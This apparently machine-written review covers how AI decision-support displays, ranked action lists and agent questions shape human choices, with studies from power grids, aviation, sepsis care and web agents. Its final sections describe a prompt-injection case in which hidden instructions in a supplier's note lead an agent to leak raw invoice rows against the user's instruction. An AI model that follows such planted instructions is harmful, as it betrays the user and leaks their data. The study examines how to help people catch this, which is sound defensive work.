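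The AI agent was a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games. It calculated a Q-value for putting out each burning tile. The system used these values to decide which tiles the player could select, and faded the other burning tiles.

The rule for choosing the action set first rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

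The top action is always in the set. Any other action is in the set if

scaled score + W ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses and W is a small random boost. With ε at 0 and almost no boost, the set contains only the top action, so the AI agent is effectively playing alone. With ε at 1, the set contains every action and the player is on their own.

Without the boost, the rule gives these results for the five switching actions.

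| Action | Score | Scaled score | In the set at ε = 0.1 | In the set at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 77 | 0.925 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 74 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| D | 56 | 0.4 | No | No |
| E | 40 | 0 | No | No |

### Finding the best ε

The random boost makes it easier to search for a good ε. Without it, B would enter the set suddenly when ε reached 0.075, and a tiny change in ε could make a large difference to the result. In the study, W was the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and every action except the top one got the same boost. B would then be in the set about 13% of the time at ε = 0.06 and 62% of the time at ε = 0.07. Straitouri and colleagues prove that, with the boost, the average result changes smoothly with ε, so games played at one value also give information about nearby values.

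The search first divides the range of ε, from 0 to 1, into two halves and plays some games at the midpoint of each. It drops any part whose average result is too far behind the best, cuts each remaining part in half, and plays more games at the new midpoints. It repeats this until the budget of games runs out, then returns the midpoint with the best average in the last round. Most of the games therefore go to promising values of ε.

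The researchers tested the search on results from the human games. Across 100 runs, it got closer to the best ε than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 values. This test is the main evidence that the search works, because the mathematical guarantee is uninformative at the settings they used, where the formula for the probability of failure gives a number above 1. The search did not save human effort in this study, since people had already played about 400 games at each of about 40 values of ε. One of the runs had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played, so it must have reused results.

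### The gains

With the best ε, players' average reward was 29.65% higher than when people played alone and 2.31% higher than when the AI agent played alone. A significance test on games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12 gave a p-value of 0.01.

The reward in the game is negative, roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so a reward that is 30% higher means about 30% fewer tiles lost. If people alone lost 50 tiles, people with the system would lose about 35.2 and the AI agent alone about 36. Letting the AI agent play alone would thus have achieved most of the improvement over unaided players, since it cuts losses by about 28%. Because the map has only 100 tiles, the extra gain from involving people is at most two tiles per game.

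That gain is still interesting because people who were much worse than the AI agent improved on it. The players and the agent saw the same map, so private information can't explain this. A plausible explanation is that small differences between Q-values are mostly error, and people are reasonably good at choosing among tiles the network rates about equally. A useful test would be to have software pick at random from the same action sets. If it did as well as the players, their judgement would not be adding anything.

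### Reasons for caution

The best ε probably looks better than it is, for the same reason that the top action in a ranking does. The researchers compared about 40 values and used the same games to choose the best one and to measure the gain they reported for it. The range also runs from something close to the AI agent alone to something close to people alone, so the best value is almost certain to look at least as good as both, even if combining them doesn't improve performance.

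The p-value of 0.01 does not account for this selection. A plain t-test also treats the games as independent, although each person played ten. However, several neighbouring values of ε beat the AI agent, which would be less likely if the gain were pure luck. The 30% gain over unaided players is far too large for selection to explain. The next step in testing the 2.3% gain is to fix ε at 0.1 and have new people play new games.

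Choosing ε purely by trial also gives little indication of whether the same value would work elsewhere. Hullman and colleagues warn against treating people as a black box and searching for the best-performing setting, because that setting may change with a slightly different task or group of people. Here the players were members of the public with a few minutes of training in a simple game. An experienced grid operator might do better with a longer list, or might be hindered more by being unable to choose an action outside it.

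Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game, and that using a different ε for each situation might work better than a single one. The second point is more important than it sounds because, with rescaling, an action that nobody would choose can determine whether the operator has a choice at all. If the search had never found action E, the lowest score would be 56 instead of 40, and B's scaled score would fall from 0.925 to 0.875. At ε = 0.1, B would then drop out and the operator would have only A.

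The opposite can happen too. If three actions scored 80, 60 and −1,000, the second would have a scaled score of 0.98 and be in the set, despite scoring 20 points lower than the first. For a power grid, it would probably be better to set the margin in meaningful units, such as percentage points of line load, and to widen it when the forecast is uncertain.

### Should the operator be able to leave the list?

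A strict set prevents the operator from correcting a bad list. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the screen offers A and B, but both would switch equipment in the substation where a repair crew is working. The operator knows that C is safe but can't choose it, so the knowledge that justified having a person there goes unused.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies this problem. It defines *counterfactual harm* as a case where a person who would have been right alone is wrong because of the system. Suppose operators alone find the best action in 76 of 100 overloads, and a strict list raises this to 90. The net gain of 14 could include 4 overloads where operators would have found the best action alone but the list left it out, offset by 18 where the list corrected a failure.

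A designer can estimate this harm before anyone uses the system by taking records of what operators chose on their own and counting the cases in which they were right but the list would have left out their choice. The count is exact if a shorter list that still includes the right answer never makes anyone do worse. If that is true only on average, the count is a minimum. Straitouri and colleagues use this count to find thresholds that keep the average harm below a chosen limit. In data from two experiments, they found a trade-off between harm and accuracy.

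Whether a few new failures are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. In the picture experiment, every wrong label was equally bad, so counting them was enough. In a control room, suppose operators with a lenient list would choose an action outside it 40 times in a year, making things slightly worse 30 times and better 10 times. Judged by count alone, a strict list is better. But if the 30 mistakes cost some money and one of the 10 corrections keeps a crew from being electrocuted, the lenient list is clearly better.

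The evidence for strict sets also comes from people who had little basis for correcting a list. They had no expertise and saw the same pictures or map as the model. Under those conditions, departures from the list are most likely to be mistakes. The experiments can't show how often a senior grid operator would be right to depart from the list, and whether to use a strict set depends on that. It would also be unfair to blame an operator for not choosing an action that the software had blocked. And if a system deliberately left an action off the list, a strict set would prevent the operator from correcting the omission.

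Straitouri and colleagues, who proposed strict sets, did not want them to be absolute. In 2022 they compared them to aircraft systems that restrict what a pilot can do in normal flight, and noted that an expert may still need to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. A control room could similarly let the operator leave the list after giving a reason or getting a colleague's agreement. This would be harder than clicking "Other", so it might prevent most careless departures from the list and still allow for the repair crew. But none of these experiments tested this, and even a short delay could matter in an emergency.

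For a power grid, it seems best to start with a lenient list and record every time an operator chooses an action outside it. The company can then simulate both that action and the best action on the list, and ask the operator about anything the simulator doesn't include. If going outside the list nearly always makes things worse in some routine kind of overload, the company could reasonably use a strict list with an exit for those overloads. The list should always include doing nothing, because otherwise an operator offered only harmful switching actions would have to carry out one.

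## How order, scores and timing on the screen affect the choice

Operators in two control rooms could see the same five switching actions and choose differently. One room might show the list as soon as a line overloads, with action A already selected, while the other might show it only after the operator has looked at the line loads. Most experiments on such differences were done outside power grids, and one of the most detailed is about rerouting aircraft.

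### The flight-planning experiments

Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, tested three versions of a planning program on 30 airline pilots in the early 1990s. The pilots had to find new routes around storms for aircraft already in the air. Ten pilots used each version:

- With the *sketching* version, the pilot drew a route from one waypoint to the next, and the program worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
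- With the *on-request* version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The *automatic* version had both of these tools, but it also displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem.

All three versions gave access to the same weather data. The pilots worked through the same four flights, thinking aloud. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. The results below are for the pilots.

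On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic version suggested a poor route to the east, between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. A route further west was more sensible. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so its search did not account for this danger, and the researchers had picked the flight for that reason.

| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route | Pilots who explored more than one general direction in detail |
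|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On-request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Four pilots accepted the poor route with the automatic version, and one did with the sketching version. Smith and colleagues emphasise this fourfold difference, but if the version had made no difference, chance would still divide the five at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

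The think-aloud records are better evidence than the count. They are clearest for a flight from Portland, where the program's route passed safely north of a storm. Six of the ten sketching pilots chose a route further north. To draw a route, they had to pick each waypoint on a map, and at one of them they noticed how close the next leg would come to the storm. That led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Nearly all the pilots who got a finished route from the program looked at it on the national map, checked the fuel and time, and accepted it. Four sketching pilots also worked out routes on both sides of the storm, but none of the other 20 pilots did. These differences are too large to be explained by chance.

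An early suggestion narrowed the search on the Portland flight. On the Cheyenne flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version did explore an alternative. Several of them worked out the western route, rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and returned to the program's route without examining the uncertainty in the weather around it. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. These pilots treated the suggestion as the route to take unless an alternative had no faults. A designer who only counted the options each pilot opened would have wrongly concluded that the automatic version encouraged the most careful decisions.

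Leaving pilots to find their own routes had drawbacks too. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketching pilots went south of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three sketching pilots never looked at the winds. On the Cheyenne flight, one sketching pilot went around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. He had found the route by himself, choosing one waypoint at a time and never comparing whole routes.

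Smith and colleagues suggest that the program should show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. Showing two routes still seems better than showing one, partly because pilots have different priorities. On a fourth flight, from Albuquerque, the northern route was slightly shorter but the storm was drifting towards it. Five of the ten sketching pilots went north and four went south, and the researchers considered neither choice wrong.

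### Options from both the operator and the computer

Smith and colleagues also want pilots to be able to build their own routes even when the computer offers some. That can hurt performance in a fast-moving task. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people run a simulated control task and varied whether the person, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

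The most likely reason joint generation did worse is that it takes longer. Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to think of some options, 15 to read the computer's list and 10 to compare the two. By then the situation has changed, whereas an operator with only one set of options could have acted much sooner. The computer's list might also interrupt the operator's thinking or make the operator doubt a good idea. A simple test would be to pause the simulation while people decide. If joint generation still did worse, time could not be the whole explanation.

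This is a reason to be careful with a screen that shows five switching actions and an empty box for the operator's own idea while a line is about to disconnect. The pilots were under less pressure, with about an hour and a half for four flights. People did better with the computer's options alone than with a mixture, so the result isn't evidence against a list that the AI system writes by itself.

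Endsley and Kaber also found that people had a lower workload and better awareness of the situation when the computer selected the option, although performance improved only slightly. In this task, making the choice may have taken people's attention away from the situation, contrary to the common argument that operators should choose because choosing keeps them informed.

### Ranked treatments for sepsis

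Of these experiments, a study of sepsis treatment comes closest to having people choose from a list of scored actions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often disagree about how to treat it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from hospital records. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on past patients' records that estimates Q-values for 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

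Each clinician saw a different display for each patient, always in this order:

1. the patient's data, with no AI advice
2. a recommendation in words
3. the recommendation and a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient
4. the recommendation and a bar chart of five treatments ranked by score, with colours for how often clinicians had given each one to similar patients

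The display made little difference to the clinicians' choices. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with each of the three AI displays, and 33% of the time without seeing its advice. Each percentage is based on 24 decisions, so the gap is about two decisions. The researchers deliberately picked cases where the AI disagreed with common practice, so agreement would presumably be higher in routine use.

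Clinicians rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the ranked list than when they had no AI. They also tended to find the list more useful than the plain recommendation, but that difference could be due to chance. Because clinicians always saw the list last, practice with the AI or growing distrust of it may have affected all these results.

The effect of the scores also cannot be separated from that of the colours. One clinician had planned to restart vasopressors, but chose fluids after seeing how few colleagues had restarted them. Others objected to the colours, fearing that they would lead beginners to copy common mistakes.

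Sivaraman and colleagues found four ways of responding to the AI:

- Seven clinicians *ignored* it and kept to their own plan every time, although it sometimes made them less confident.
- Twelve *negotiated*, accepting parts of a recommendation and changing or postponing others.
- Three *considered* it, meaning they accepted the whole recommendation when they were unsure and rejected it when they weren't.
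- Two *relied* on it for at least part of every decision.

A clinician who negotiated might agree to both fluids and vasopressors, but give the fluids first and wait a couple of hours to see whether the patient still needed the vasopressors. In 14 of their 36 decisions, these clinicians agreed with the AI about one of the two treatments but not the other. A study that recorded only acceptance or rejection would not capture such delays or partial agreement.

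Negotiating is sensible, but a score applies only to the action as proposed. If a system gives 80 to fluids and vasopressors together, that number does not apply to fluids alone. On a power grid, if action A moves two connections in a substation and the operator moves only one, the resulting layout could be worse than both A and doing nothing. A screen that lets operators change an action should therefore calculate a new score before they confirm it.

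### Showing the evidence before the advice

Amazon puts an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of this order on 278 people in the United States. Each participant rated four products, imagining they were buying for a friend. They rated each product after reading the seller's description, then again after each of two further sources, an AI summary and a set of four customer reviews. Some saw the summary first and others saw the reviews first. The researchers had edited real summaries to make a positive and a negative version for each product.

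On a five-point scale, the AI summary moved people's opinion of a product about 0.9 points in its direction when they read it before the reviews, but only 0.4 points when they read it afterward. The reviews had about the same effect in either position, so the explanation Wang, Goyal and colleagues give, that people anchor on the first source, does not quite fit. Perhaps a summary adds little once people have read some of the evidence.

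People also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. The summary had a larger effect than the reviews in about 28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. Asking operators whether the AI influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out.

A more radical option is to remove the recommendation altogether. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this with the usual design in an experiment where 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI. Others got recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

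Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence. Benk and Miller measured this with two formulas from signal detection theory:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F)).

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and F is the share of false themes that they accept. Z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling real themes from false ones. A lower c means the person needs less evidence to accept a theme.

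Suppose half the themes are real. Someone who accepts 70% of the real themes and 30% of the false ones is right 70% of the time, with a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. Someone who accepts 80% and 42% is right 69% of the time, with a d′ of 1.04 and a c of −0.32. The two are almost equally accurate, but the second accepts many more false themes.

Compared with having no AI, c was 0.19 lower when people had a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower with a recommendation and exploration tools, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. With evidence alone, it was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller take this as support for showing evidence without a recommendation. However, 0.09 is fairly close to 0.19, so the advantage over a recommendation alone is uncertain. People also took longer with evidence alone, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds with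 a recommendation alone.

A lower threshold is not always bad. People without AI were very cautious in this task and tended to say no. A push towards action might help an operator who hesitates too long before switching, but it would add wear and risk without any benefit if the operator already switches too often. A control room would need to know which error its operators make before choosing a display to correct it.

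### Advice from several AI systems

A screen could also show how several AI systems rate each action. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested advice from more than one AI with 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They gave their own answer, read the AI advice, and then gave a final answer. In the main study, 260 of them got advice from one, three or five AIs, each right in 70% of cases.

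Three AIs helped people more than one AI did on two of the three tasks. On the income task, people's final answers were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Increasing the number to five brought no further gain.

Agreement among the AIs was very persuasive, even when they were wrong. People whose first answer about income was right kept it 60% of the time when two of the three AIs disagreed with them, but only 21% of the time when all three did. When five AIs split three to two, people's answers did not improve significantly after the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba think the disagreement confused them.

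The AIs in this experiment were small models trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. For the same reason, displaying "All five models prefer A" is risky unless the models use different data or methods. Showing the basis for a dissenting model's rating, such as a different wind forecast, would be more useful because the operator may be able to check it.

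### Listing the likeliest option first

Designers of everyday software often get advice that conflicts with some of this evidence. Apple's *Multiple options* recommends listing the likeliest option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it by default so that people can act without reading every option. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) includes the same advice in its review of company guidelines. As a condition, Apple tells developers to verify that a model's confidence values correspond to the quality of its results.

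This is good advice for a phone, where a user who sees the wrong preselected reply loses only a second picking another. In a control room, operators could accept a preselected action because they had found a fault in the alternative, as some pilots did with the eastern route on the Cheyenne flight. Preselection also saves time by letting people skip the other options, but reading those options is the operator's job. A grid company should probably not preselect anything unless the line will disconnect before anyone can read the list.

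Sorting the list by score is easier to defend, because an operator who has time to read only one action should read the one with the best score, and an unsorted list makes everyone search for it. But sorting might also make people favour the top action more than its score justifies.

None of these experiments measures the size of that effect. To measure it, researchers would have to show the same action in first and in third place, or the same list with and without scores. The automatic flight planner differed from the other versions in both timing and recommendations, and the sepsis chart combined rank, scores and popularity. In the labelling trials by Cresswell and colleagues, participants saw neither the scores nor the ranking.

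A grid company could measure the effect of position at little risk by randomizing which of two tied actions appears on top. If position doesn't matter, operators should choose the upper action in about 100 of 200 such cases. If they choose it in 130, its position is almost certainly influencing them. In training, the company could also test the effect of scores by hiding them in a random half of the exercises.

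Zhao and Xu also repeat Apple's advice to turn confidence values into concepts people already understand, and to show numbers where people expect statistics. Grid operators work with line loads all day, so "busiest line at 85% of its limit" probably means more to them than a score of 80.

### Klein's objection

The psychologist Gary Klein doubts that experts normally choose from lists. In the 1980s, Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires, and the commanders seldom described comparing options. They recognised what kind of fire it was and thought of an action that usually works. Then they imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision-making*. If grid operators think the same way, a table of five scored actions makes them compare options when they otherwise would not,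 and may disrupt a faster process they are good at.

The sepsis study gives this objection some support. Many of the clinicians formed a plan from the patient's data and then used the AI to confirm or adjust it, and seven ignored the AI.

One reply is that recognition works only for situations an expert has met before and learned from. Klein accepted this limit in a 2009 article with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They agreed that people should trust intuition only where the environment is regular enough to learn and they get good feedback. Grid operators may well recognise a common overload on a familiar line, but nobody has experience of most of the million layouts a search can reach, and a new wind farm can cause overloads no operator has seen.

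A workable action can also be clearly worse than the best one. The sketching pilots who went south on the Oakland flight were experienced professionals, and their routes were safe, but the northern route was faster and used less fuel. The first workable action may be the right choice when there are only seconds to decide, but someone who settles for it with half an hour to plan misses the chance to find a better one.

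A third reply is that interviews record how experts remember deciding, and experts may have forgotten quick comparisons they made. Even if their memories are accurate, they describe decisions made without help, so they can't show that experts would do worse with a good list.

I think the objection is strongest as an argument about the order of events.

An operator could name an action first, and the system could then simulate it, report any problems and show alternatives only if they were clearly better. This would help the operator imagine the action before taking it, as Klein's commanders did. It might also reveal things the operator knows that aren't in the system, such as where a crew is working. But it is a form of joint generation, which did badly in Endsley and Kaber's experiment. Committing to an answer first is also weak protection against bad advice, since everyone in Tsuchiya and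 Baba's study did so and many still gave up right answers.

### Design choices

| Design choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the line loads and forecasts before the list | AI summaries had less influence on people who had already read reviews | It delays the list in an emergency |
| Offer the best action of each type instead of one suggestion | Pilots tended to treat a single finished route as the default | Nobody tested it in the flight experiments, and operators may overlook types that are missing |
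| Sort by score but select nothing | The best-rated action is easy to find, and the operator still has to make a choice | It takes an extra step, and the top position may still attract people |
| Show the same checks for every action, side by side | Pilots rejected one route for a fault without examining the other as closely | The screen becomes more crowded |
| Let the operator change an action, then score it again | Half the clinicians in the sepsis study wanted only part of some recommendations | It needs a fast simulator |
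| Ask for the operator's own action first | It suits experts who recognise a familiar problem | It takes time, and generating options jointly can make performance worse |
| Show evidence without a recommendation | People's threshold for saying yes stayed close to what it was without AI | Decisions took longer and were no more accurate |

When to show the list depends on how long the operator has to act. If a line will disconnect in two minutes, the system should show its sorted list at once, with the main risk beside each action. Asking for the operator's own idea at that point would probably do more harm than good. When planning for tomorrow, the operator can study the forecast, sketch a remedy and only then open the list. The same software could support both by choosing the screen according to the time left before the line disconnects.

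## Robots and software agents that stop and ask the user to choose

A household robot or an online shopping agent takes many small steps in a single task, and its user handed over the task to avoid supervising them. At each step, the system has to decide whether to act alone or stop and offer the user a choice. A grid assistant, by contrast, shows its list of proposed actions when a line is overloaded, and an operator is already there to read it.

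In principle, asking is worthwhile when

p_alone × L > p_asked × L + q,

where p_alone is the chance of a wrong choice if the system acts alone, p_asked is the chance of one if the user decides, L is the cost of a wrong choice and q is the cost of the question. Suppose a shopping agent has a 40% chance of picking a flavour the user dislikes, the user would pick wrongly 5% of the time, and exchanging the product takes ten minutes. Acting alone then costs four minutes on average. Asking costs 30 seconds in expected mistakes plus perhaps 20 seconds for the question, so the agent should ask. If its own chance of a mistake were only 6%, it should go ahead. The hard part is estimating that chance, because language models are often confident when they are wrong.

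### Which bowl goes in the microwave?

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. Most later work starts from this method. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
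2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right. The probability it gives each letter is that action's score.
3. A conformal threshold, calibrated on 400 example cases, removes the unlikely actions.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to choose. A user who picks E says what to do instead, and a user who finds no right answer on the list stops the robot.

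A task with several steps needs a threshold that keeps the right action among the options more often at each step. If the right action were kept 85% of the time at each of three independent steps, it would be kept at all three only 61% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks, using the lowest score that any correct action received in each task.

They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds actions from the top of the ranking until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. They tuned that rule to produce correct plans about as often as KnowNo, so that the two would differ mainly in how often the robot asked.

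| Test on real robots | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking the user was clearly helpful, and KnowNo asked less often than the simpler rule. It still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, although the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. When they replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still met its target but asked in 86% of kitchen tasks.

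In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that users always answer correctly. If they answered one question in ten wrongly, the completion rate of a robot that asked in 67% of tasks could fall by almost seven more percentage points.

The guarantee also does little to limit mistakes in the actions the robot takes without asking. In the kitchen, 13% of plans were wrong and the robot acted alone in 33% of tasks. If all the wrong plans were among those tasks, about 39% of its unaided actions would have been wrong. Mistakes made without asking are the most worrying, since a user who sees a bad list can at least stop the robot. The threshold doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a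 drink in the wrong bin.

### Asking less, and asking for the right kind of help

Several later methods try to remove unnecessary questions. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether the action is feasible. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) instead changes the training, penalising a small model whenever a wrong action stays above the threshold alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the model asked at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It finished 50% of missions without asking any questions, up from 41%, with no loss of accuracy. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets its threshold by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed, because one uncertain movement can affect everything that follows.

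Asking the user to choose doesn't help much when the robot can't do what the user wants. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) had a robot arm generate ten possible movements, predict the outcome of each and describe it in words. A language model then scored the different outcomes and a "none of the above" option. If only one outcome passed a threshold set by conformal prediction, the robot acted. If several passed, it asked the user to choose. If only "none of the above" passed, it asked a person to correct its movement by remote control, and later learned from the correction.

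One of Yuan and colleagues' instructions was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, a language model tends to choose that hole, even though the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the model list the user's possible intentions before it scored the outcomes. Asking the model to reason step by step worked badly because the model then overestimated the ambiguity, which in some cases led to a question almost every time.

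In a task with a cup, people had to correct the robot arm during about 6% of its movement, compared with 10% when they watched constantly and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its control program disagreed. However, Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as just one step of correction, which may understate how much it interrupts someone.

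### Choices a user doesn't know exist

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied web agents for blind and low-vision people. Four people first used an ordinary agent for a week. It reported finishing 484 of their requests, but 182 of those had left a choice open. In 107 the user had left out a detail, such as a travel date, and in the other 75, several options fitted the request. When the researchers later went through examples with the participants, they found that the participants had been unaware of the choice in 95% of such situations.

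For example, one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several equally cheap products without mentioning their flavours or ratings. A sighted user might have noticed the other products on the screen.

Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues then built, checks for such choices at every step. It first completes any action needed to reveal the options, such as sorting the products by price. Its language model then writes questions about possible ambiguities ("Do several products have the lowest price?") and answers each with yes, no, can't tell or not important. If no answer is yes, the agent continues. Otherwise, it checks whether it has enough detail for the user to decide and looks up anything missing, such as flavours and ratings. Then it pauses and shows the options in a form that works with a screen reader.

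The researchers tested this on 256 web tasks, half of which needed a pause. Success meant pausing at the right step or, where no pause was needed, finishing the task without one.

| Agent | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base agent, simply told to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
| OpenAI's web agent Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
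| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

Morae's small overall lead depends on the even mix of tasks that needed a pause and tasks that didn't. The lead would disappear if fewer than about 42% of tasks needed a pause, and in the field study 38% did (182 of 484). About four in ten of Morae's pauses were wrong. Morae used GPT-4o, and current models would surely complete more of these tasks, but they would still lack information about a user's tastes, such as a preferred flavour.

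Ten blind or low-vision people then tried three agents on nine tasks. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the base agent that Morae extends. They also made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae. They took longer with it, averaging 129 seconds, compared with 87 with Operator and 56 with the base agent. All ten preferred Morae, so the choices seem to have been worth the extra time to them.

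One participant wanted Morae to show how confident it was in the options it suggested, saying, "A confidence score or similar cue would help me decide when to interrupt." For the sparkling water, separate scores for product facts and user preferences would be useful, because a single score would mix the two. The agent could be 95% sure that a product is sweetened, which it can check, and have no idea whether the user prefers lemon to cherry. Another participant wanted to set how often the agent pauses. Peng and colleagues suggest learning a threshold for each user and type of action, so that the agent would pause more readily at a payment page than when scrolling.

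### The cost of frequent questions

Mistakes also take more work to fix the longer they go unnoticed. If an agent goes wrong at step 2 of 20 and the user only checks the result, 19 steps may need redoing. A check after step 5 would reduce that to four. But a participant in an early study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step, since that defeats the purpose of using an agent.

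Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise web agents. Most of them checked the final result and, if it looked wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers turned this into a model of the user's time. For each possible place for the next check, the model adds the time the check takes to the expected time spent finding and redoing mistakes, based on the chance that the agent gets each step right. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the best set of checks. It schedules more checks when steps are unreliable or slow and fewer when the checks themselves take long.

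They tested the schedule on 48 people with a simulated agent whose errors and speed they controlled. Compared with a single check at the end, it cut the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. The model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong, so it suits errors such as a wrong date better than choices such as which hotel to book. In the early study, an agent booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants had trouble saying whether this was a mistake. For a choice like that, the agent needs to show the alternatives before it books.

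### Approving a single action

Many agents ask for permission without offering alternatives. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what people need to see to give permission sensibly. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the earlier steps show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

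Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
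| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last screen added a sentence that people could check against the log, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". This may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

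Unsafe requests should be much rarer in everyday use than in the study. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the last screen would prevent about three more unsafe approvals than the short description. It would also lead to about 58 more refusals of legitimate requests and take almost five more hours. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries. People would probably become less careful after hundreds of harmless requests.

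Participants in this study did not choose between actions. A list might have made the danger easier to see, because users could have compared "send the totals" with "send the raw rows" and seen the difference at once. But a list does not protect users if every option has the same hidden fault. If an agent offered to send report.csv now, send it tomorrow, or convert it to a PDF first, all three options would leak the same rows. Each option therefore needs the same information about its consequences as a single action awaiting approval.

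### Harm built from harmless steps

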